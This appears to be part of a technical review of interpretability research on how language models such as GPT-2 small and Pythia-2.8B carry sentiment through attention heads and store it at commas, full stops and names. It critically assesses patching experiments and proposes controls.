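Tigges and colleagues also traced part of the circuit for ToyMoodStory in Pythia-2.8B, which has 1,024 heads. They paired stories in which John hates parties and Mary loves them with stories in which the attitudes are reversed.

Heads 12.2, 14.4, 17.19, 20.10 and 22.5 had the largest effects on the answer. At the last token, "very", they read most from the repeated name or from "feels". Neither word is positive or negative, so earlier heads must have written the sentiment there. At those two tokens, these earlier heads attended most to the comma after the queried person's preference, as in "John hates parties,".

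| Head | At the repeated name and "feels" | At the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 12.17 | Reads the comma and writes sentiment | No role reported |
| 12.2, 14.4, 20.10 | Read the comma and write sentiment | Read the name and "feels" |
| 17.19 | No comma reading | Reads the name and "feels", and also the full stops after the preferences |
| 22.5 | No comma reading | Reads "feels" almost exclusively |

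Three of the heads have two roles. For example, head 20.10 can use head 12.17's output at "John" when it processes "very", and also copy from the comma when it processes "John". The question about head 8.5 in GPT-2 small also applies to head 22.5, because "feels" always comes immediately before "very".

This account is missing some heads. Head 12.2 influences the answer by reading the name and "feels", but it can't read what other heads write in layer 12 or later, so at least one head in layers 0 to 11 must write useful information at those tokens. The researchers don't name any. They also didn't fully trace how sentiment gets to the comma. The sentiment there can come from "hates" but not from "avoids", which appears later in the sentence.

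The study's 2023 preprint describes the comma-reading heads as relying "partially" on the comma, and the 2024 revision changes this to "primarily". Both versions cite the same path patching chart for heads 12.2 and 12.17, in which the routes from the comma have the largest effect of any position. That effect could still be less than half of the total, so "partially" is the safer reading. Finding out how much of the sentiment passes through punctuation overall would take a separate measurement.

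According to the preprint, the researchers used only the first 16 ToyMoodStory prompts for experiments that required a lot of computation. If the prompts are sorted by name, nearly all 16 could be about the same few people.

### Thresholds and small effects

The count of nine heads depends on the thresholds Tigges and colleagues chose. A 5% threshold gave four heads in the first round, and unspecified lower thresholds added three more. Head 7.5, with a 4% effect, would have failed the original threshold. An even lower threshold would presumably have added more heads.

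A threshold applied to one head at a time can also miss heads that matter as a group. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) searched Gemma-3-27B for the heads that carry information about an upcoming rhyme. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, but patching five together produced about three-quarters of the effect of replacing the residual stream at the best layer. If sentiment in GPT-2 small also depends on groups of individually weak heads, they could account for some of the missing quarter in the validation.

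Self-repair can make a head's effect look even smaller when the receivers are 8.5 and 9.2, because later heads such as 10.1 and 10.4 recompute their own outputs and may compensate. The 7% and 4% figures could therefore understate how much 7.1 and 7.5 contribute. Self-repair can't affect the first round of path patching, where only the conversion to logits comes after the receiver.

Larger models may not have such compact circuits. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) measured how a model's yes or no answer influences its next one, and patched the ten most influential heads in models of different sizes. These heads carried the whole effect in the smallest models, 41% to 79% of it in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 28% to 40% in models with 70 to 72 billion. Ten random heads never carried more than 10%. Although the task is different, these results are a reason not to expect nine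 heads to be enough for sentiment in a much larger model.

### The neglected MLPs

Both circuits consist only of attention heads, so they leave out any processing between the heads. For example, the MLP in layer 7 might transform what head 7.1 writes at "movie" into a form that head 8.5 can use. Path patching, as the paper's glossary defines it, would miss this route because it holds every other component before the receiver fixed.

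The share of an effect that attention heads carry varies by task. *Beyond Patching* (2026) studied subject–verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are") in GPT-2 small and found that patching attention heads recovered only about 25% to 35% of the effect, regardless of how the heads were ranked. The paper attributes much of the remainder to MLPs. The sentiment heads account for considerably more, a 75% shift, perhaps because the film template requires little more than moving the sentiment of two words to the end. A task that changes a word's meaning would probably depend more on MLPs.

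### Whether later work finds the same heads

Neither circuit appears to have a published head-by-head replication. In the closest recent study of sentiment in GPT-2, Hatua patched whole layers and left individual heads to future work. In his tests of how context changes sentiment, the five most important layers were 7 to 11, which contain eight of the nine heads. This match is weak support, though, because his final-layer classifier favours late layers anyway.

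To find heads that drive particular emotions, *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) sets each head's output to zero and measures how far the last token's projection onto an emotion direction falls. This finds heads that write to the direction, whether or not later components use what they write. Path patching instead measures effects on the answer, so it can find heads that affect the answer through any direction. Running both methods on GPT-2 small would show whether heads such as 10.1 and 10.4 write along the sentiment direction.

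Some of the nine heads appear to have other roles in ordinary text. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which lists possible roles for heads in GPT-2 small, associates 9.10 with phrases that join two things, such as "from X to", and 9.2 with completing complex concepts such as discrimination, safety and a diagnosis of death. Several of the topics listed for 9.2 are emotionally charged, so its role in film reviews may be part of a broader one. For 9.10, reading sentiment from "movie" looks more like a side effect of a grammatical role. The labels in the film-review circuit describe what the heads do in one template, and a template about restaurants or people might involve different heads.

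### The missing "not"

Neither template contains a negation, so the circuits show how a model carries sentiment to the answer but not how it first adjusts that sentiment for negation. Tigges and colleagues report that the answer to the film prompts doesn't depend on what other components add at the adjective and the verb. The value from the initial lookup is apparently enough for those prompts, but it can't be enough for "not good".

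The nine heads might still handle "not good" without additional carriers. In GPT-2 small, negated words change sign after a few layers, and the earliest of the nine heads is in layer 6. If "good" is already negative by then, heads 6.4 and 7.1 would copy a negative value to "movie", and the later heads would read it as usual. The heads that Al Mofael and colleagues link to negation, L4H4 and L5H11, are not among the nine, but they are in earlier layers and so could act first.

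The model could also carry "not" and "good" to the end separately and combine them there. To test this, a researcher could pair "I thought this movie was not good" with "I thought this movie was also good", drop the clause with the verb, and keep the same ending. Path patching with head 7.1 as the receiver would show whether components that act at "good" change what the head copies. If they don't, and the model still answers correctly, the negation must reach the answer by another path.

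## Testing whether commas, full stops and names store sentiment

Some attention heads in GPT-2 small copy sentiment to the second "movie" in a film review, and later heads read it from there. Tigges and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia-2.8B at commas, full stops and a repeated name. They call this the summarization motif. The model gathers the sentiment of earlier text at a token with no sentiment of its own, called a summary token, and uses the stored sentiment to produce its answer.

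The idea has a precedent in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT's designers added a special token to every text so that a classifier could label the whole text from that token's vector. GPT-2 and Pythia have no such token. If the claim is right, they learned to use ordinary punctuation for a similar purpose.

If commas store sentiment, later components depend on what the comma holds. This would be false if changing the sentiment there had no effect on the answer. Finding sentiment at a comma is not enough to establish it, since every token after "hates" can attend to "hates" and pick some up. The claim would also be much less interesting if the same change at "them" or "whenever" mattered just as much, because the model would then be spreading sentiment over all the later tokens. Tigges and colleagues tested whether commas matter, but report no comparison with other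 neutral words.

### Separating the phrase from the punctuation

The main test uses ToyMoodStory prompts. A prompt might include the sentence "John loves parties, and joins them whenever possible" and a question about how John feels. In the partner story, John hates parties and Mary loves them.

Heads at the end of the prompt could read John's attitude from "loves" or from the comma after "parties". Swapping the word "loves" for "hates" would change both routes, because the comma would pick up the new sentiment too. Tigges and colleagues separated the routes by patching value vectors, which hold the content that a head copies from a token:

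1. Run the model on both stories and save the value vectors at every token, along with the attention weights.
2. Run it again on one story, with the attention weights fixed at the values they had for that story.
3. During this run, replace the value vectors at selected tokens with those from the partner story.
4. Measure how much the logit difference between "excited" and "nervous" changes.

| Value vectors replaced | Change in logit difference |
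|---|---|
| The phrases before the commas, with the punctuation held at its old values | −38% |
| The two commas and two full stops | −37% |
| All of them | −75% |

Holding the punctuation at its old values stops the phrases from affecting the answer through it, so the −38% measures their effect by other routes. The −37% measures their effect through the punctuation. The two effects are almost equal and add up to the total, so Tigges and colleagues conclude that half of the phrases' effect on the answer passes through summary tokens.

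The study's 2023 preprint describes patching "the two commas alone", but the 2024 revision includes the full stops and reports the same −37%. The full stop comes after "joins" or "avoids", verbs that also reveal the person's attitude. If the researchers patched the full stops, some of the 37% may come from that second verb and not from the phrase before the comma.

There is no equivalent percentage for names. The evidence that the model stores sentiment at the repeated "John" comes from attention patterns and path patching of individual heads, so it does not show how much of the total effect passes through the name.

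### Why the attention weights have to be frozen

Changing a value vector doesn't affect the attention weights in the same layer, but it changes that layer's output to the residual stream, which later layers use to calculate their own attention weights. After a patch at the comma, a later head might stop attending to the comma, so the patch would have little effect even if the model normally relied on it.

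Suppose that one head at the last token gives a weight of 0.25 to the verb and 0.2 to the comma. When John hates parties, the value vectors there are worth −4 and −5 on the scale from "nervous" to "excited". In the partner story they are worth +4 and +5. All the numbers are invented:

| Patch | From the verb | From the comma | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Verb only | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
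| Comma only, weights frozen | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| Comma only, comma's weight falls to 0.05 | −1.0 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Both, weights frozen | +1.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 |

With frozen weights, the verb and the comma are equally important. If the comma's weight can fall, patching the comma moves the answer by only 1.25 instead of 2, so the comma looks less important than the verb.

Freezing also puts the model in a state that no real text would produce. When the researchers patch only the punctuation, the activations at the phrase still represent hatred of parties, while those at the comma after it represent enjoyment. Later layers probably never received such contradictory information in training, and may process it in unusual ways.

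Because the attention weights are frozen, the experiment also misses any sentiment that the model conveys through where its heads attend. For example, a head might attend more strongly to a comma when the phrase before it is negative. This would contribute to the model's normal answers, but patching the value vectors can't transfer it from one story to the other.

### The same test in seven models

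Tigges and colleagues repeated the experiment in six other models for the revision. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Phrases only | Punctuation only | Everything | Punctuation ÷ everything | Gap between the total and the two parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | −38% | −37% | −75% | 49% | 0 points |
| Pythia-6.9B | −46% | −68% | −152% | 45% | 38 points |
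| Mistral-7B | −16% | −100% | −155% | 65% | 39 points |
| Gemma-2B | −68% | −42% | −152% | 28% | 42 points |
| Gemma-7B | −42% | −52% | −120% | 43% | 26 points |
| Qwen-1.8B | −71% | −72% | −181% | 40% | 38 points |
| Qwen-7B | −32% | −36% | −145% | 25% | 77 points |

Patching the punctuation has a substantial effect in all seven models, and in five of them the effect is larger than that of patching the phrases. This is good evidence that the result is not specific to Pythia-2.8B. The finding that punctuation carries half of the effect generalizes less well, since its share ranges from 25% to 65% across the models.

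The two parts add up to the total only in Pythia-2.8B. In Mistral-7B they come to 116%, compared with 155% for patching everything, and in Qwen-7B they come to less than half of the total. One likely reason is that neither part includes the words between the comma and the full stop, such as "joins". The parts may also interact. For example, if a later neuron responds only when the phrase and the comma agree, patching either one alone would not activate it. The shares therefore show only roughly how much information each route carries.

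The revision doesn't explain next to the table how it calculates these percentages. Its glossary defines the scale used for directional patching, on which a full reversal is 100%, but it also describes the default measure as the percentage change in logit difference, which would make the same reversal 200%.

The totals fit the plain percentage change better. As a plain change, Qwen-1.8B's −181% means that the patched model favoured the opposite answer 81% as strongly as it had favoured the original one. That is about what we would expect, because patching every value vector should have almost the same effect as swapping the stories. On the other scale, −181% would mean that the model favoured the opposite answer about 2.6 times as strongly as it had favoured the original one.

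If this reading is right, Pythia-2.8B differs from the other models. Replacing all of its value vectors reduced its original preference by only three quarters, while swapping the stories should change the logit difference by about 200%, assuming that the two stories produce equal and opposite preferences. The text can influence the last token only through the attention weights and the value vectors, so most of the effect in this model would have to come from the frozen attention weights. The punctuation's 37% would then be about half of the value vectors' effect, but less than a fifth of the full effect of the swap.

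Alternatively, the researchers may not have patched every token. The seven-model table calls the last intervention "patching full phrase values", which could leave out "joins" and the words around it. In either case, "half" is the share of the effect that this experiment could detect, not of everything the model does with the phrase.

### Adding text between the opinion and the question

If a model stores sentiment at punctuation for later use, it might rely more on the stored sentiment when the original phrase is further away. Tigges and colleagues tested this by inserting irrelevant text after shorter preference sentences, such as "John loves parties." In their example, John "has a red hat and wears it everywhere", and the story then describes his cycling before introducing Mark, who hates parties and has a purple hat.

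They again froze the attention weights and patched value vectors either at the full stops after the preferences or in the phrases before them. They report the ratio of the two effects. If the effects simply add up, a ratio of $r$ means that the full stops account for $r/(1+r)$ of the combined effect:

| Filler tokens after each preference | Full-stop effect ÷ phrase effect | Full stops' share |
|---|---|---|
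| 0 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 18 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 22 | 1.15 | 53% |

The full stops' effect rises steadily from less than a third of the phrases' effect to 15% above it. This rise is hard to dismiss as noise, although there are only four data points and the study reports no error ranges.

The rise in the ratio is harder to interpret because the study doesn't report the full stops' effect and the phrases' effect separately. As distance increases, the full stops' effect might grow, or it might stay the same while the phrases' effect shrinks. Both effects could even shrink, with the phrases' effect shrinking faster. In that case, the full stops would keep more of their influence than the phrases, but the model would be less sensitive to John's attitude overall.

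Besides increasing the distance, the filler adds commas and full stops and mentions John again as "he". The model could gather sentiment at any of these tokens, in which case patching only the first full stop would miss part of it. A cleaner comparison would put the same filler at the start of the story, so that the total length stayed the same and only the distance from the preference to the question changed.

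Tigges and colleagues call the result a first step, but suggest that summary tokens may become more important as models handle longer texts. That is a large extrapolation from 22 tokens, about the length of one sentence. In a text of several thousand words, a model might rely on paragraph breaks or later mentions of the person instead of the first full stop.

### Commas in real film reviews

Artificial stories might lead a model to store sentiment at punctuation, since every preference comes right before a comma. Tigges and colleagues therefore also tested ordinary writing, using the SST reviews on which they had removed the DAS sentiment direction from Pythia-2.8B at every token. This time they removed the direction only at commas, again in every layer. In another test, they replaced the whole residual stream at each comma with the average across commas.

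| What they removed | Drop in accuracy | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction at all tokens | 38 points | 71% |
| Sentiment direction at commas | 18 points | 18% |
| Everything at commas | 19 points | 17% |

Removing the sentiment direction at commas made the model lose nearly a fifth of its correct answers. This is strong evidence that commas do more than separate text, since otherwise the removal should hardly have affected the verdict. The researchers also note that they didn't exclude reviews with commas in unhelpful places. Many commas separate items in a list or come before the opinion, where there is little sentiment to store yet.

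The last two rows are almost the same, which suggests that nearly all the sentiment information at the commas lies along one direction. The match could be partly accidental, because replacing a whole vector also removes information that might have made the model less accurate.

According to the abstract of the 2023 preprint, nearly half of the loss from removing the sentiment direction everywhere comes from the commas. This is true for accuracy, where the commas account for 18 of the 38 points lost (47%), but by logit difference they account for only 18 of 71 (about 25%).

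The two figures differ because accuracy changes only when an answer crosses the line between positive and negative. If removing the direction at commas had reduced every review's logit difference by 18%, a score of 2.0 would have become 1.64 and no answer would have changed. The loss must therefore be uneven. Some reviews may depend heavily on their commas, while others may have been so close to the line that a small change was enough to flip them. Damage to a set of correct answers flips the close cases first, and further damage has to overcome larger margins. Accuracy therefore overstates a small intervention's share of the effect, so the 25% is probably the better estimate of how much sentiment passes through the commas.

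Neither share cleanly measures storage, though. The ablation at all tokens includes the last token, where the model has to form its answer whichever route the sentiment took. The researchers also didn't separately ablate the full stops in these reviews, even though a full stop at the end of a review can draw on the whole sentence and is an even more obvious place to store the sentiment than a comma in the middle.

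The researchers could remove the sentiment direction at the same number of other neutral tokens, such as "the" and "of", matched for position in the review. This is the most useful missing control, and the toy experiment lacked it too. A loss of 2 or 3 points would show that commas have a special role, while a loss of 15 points would suggest that sentiment passes through neutral tokens generally and that the researchers noticed the commas because they looked there.

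### Do models store other information at punctuation?

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found similar behaviour for the truth of a statement. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two labelled statements as examples, then asked it to judge "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They patched in the residual stream from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one token and layer at a time. The patch affected the answer at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, as expected, but also at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it.

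Neither "Canada" nor the full stop differs between the two prompts, so the model must have moved information to those positions from the city's name. Marks and Tegmark link this to the summarization that Tigges and colleagues had reported. They also found that true and false statements separated along a direction at the full stop, even when the prompt didn't ask for a judgement. At the last word, the largest differences sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed their own cluster. This suggests that one advantage of storing a summary at punctuation is that a full stop has little meaning of its own to interfere with it. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, however, summarization depended more on context.

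In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested whether full stops and question marks are necessary and sufficient for simple reasoning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on problems such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set the activations at the punctuation to zero in one layer, or set all activations except those at the punctuation to zero.

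The punctuation was necessary and sufficient in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's and none of Gemma's. In GPT-2's last five layers, accuracy stayed high even when almost all tokens except the punctuation were erased. But the question mark comes at the end of these problems, where a model like GPT-2 would normally produce its answer. By the late layers, it should hold nearly all the information needed for the answer, whether or not punctuation has a special role. When the researchers tested the two marks separately, the question mark alone was enough in those five layers, while full stops alone gave high accuracy only in layer 7.

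A second experiment by Chauhan and colleagues is better evidence of storage. They took the activation at the full stop after one sentence, such as "Ben is purple.", and put it at the full stop after "Dave is nice.", then asked the model whether Ben was purple. In GPT-2, this transferred the fact most often in layer 4. In DeepSeek, the success rate rose from just above 20% to around 60% in layer 4 and then fell. In both models, swapping the sentence's other words lost much of its effect by the same layer, as we would expect if the model had moved the information to the full stop by then. The swap had little effect in Gemma.

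These differences between models are a reason not to assume that every model stores information in punctuation. Patching punctuation did affect Gemma-2B in the sentiment stories, so the use of punctuation may depend on the task as well as the model. Chauhan and colleagues also fine-tuned all three models for their task, which could have created or removed the behaviour.

| Study | What the researchers changed or measured | How directly it tests storage |
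|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | Patched activations at each token of a statement | Directly, for truth |
| Chauhan and colleagues | Erased or swapped activations at punctuation | Directly, for facts in a reasoning task |
| Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope* | Reconstructed earlier text from single tokens, and deleted punctuation from prompts | Shows what is present, but not what the model uses |
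| Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *SepLLM* | Restricted attention mostly to punctuation and nearby tokens | Indirectly, for several tasks |

Razzhigaev and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct the text before a token from that token's activations across all layers. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation, prepositions and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns. This fits the idea that tokens with little meaning of their own can store more context. It also suggests that "the" may store as much information about earlier text as a comma does, which makes the missing control on SST more important.

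They also deleted all the punctuation from test questions. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 41.9% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and from 38.8% to 35.9% on a test that hides facts in long passages. These drops are weak evidence that the model stores information at punctuation marks, because deleting a comma also removes the grammatical information it gives. People would also find a long passage harder to read without punctuation.

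Chen and colleagues wanted to reduce the memory a transformer needs for long texts. As it writes, a transformer stores the keys and values of every earlier token in a cache, which grows with the text. They noticed that punctuation receives a lot of attention, so they kept only the first few tokens, the separators and the most recent tokens. With Llama-3-8B, this more than halved the cache on a set of mathematics problems without retraining, and performance stayed comparable.

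For older text, the model could then use only the separators and the first few tokens. Its continued success suggests that the separators hold a useful summary of the text between them. However, some of the problems' content would still be among the recent tokens, and the tokens that the model kept could already have contained information from those it later discarded. In other versions, Chen and colleagues trained the model under the same restriction. Those results show that a model can learn to compress a segment into its punctuation, but not that ordinary models do so.

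### A comma after "not good"

No published study appears to have tested whether a comma after "not good" stores the negated sentiment. ToyMoodStory doesn't contain the word "not", and Tigges and colleagues don't report their results for commas in SST separately for negated phrases.

The closest evidence comes from Marks and Tegmark, who compared statements about which country a city is in with versions containing "not", using the model's activations at the full stop. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated in opposite directions in the two sets. The directions then became roughly perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned. A simple explanation is that the activations at the full stop first reflect whether the city and country belong together, which "not" doesn't change, and only later reflect whether the whole statement is true.

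The sentiment value at a comma after "not good" could also start positive in early layers and become negative later. If the value at "good" had not yet changed sign when an attention head copied it to the comma, the comma would store the wrong sentiment, and later heads would have to correct it.

Measuring sentiment at punctuation could also reveal negations that come after the sentiment word, which a measurement at the word itself cannot detect. For example, in "I expected it to be good, but it wasn't.", the measured sentiment should be mildly positive at the comma and negative at the full stop.

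To test whether a comma stores negated sentiment, a researcher could compare "The film was not good, and overall it was very" with the same text with "also" in place of "not", and measure the difference in sentiment activation at the comma. The researcher would then freeze the attention weights and replace only the comma's value vectors with those from the "also" version. If the logit difference became more positive, the model would be using the negation stored at the comma. Repeating the patch at "and" would show whether the comma matters more than the next neutral word.
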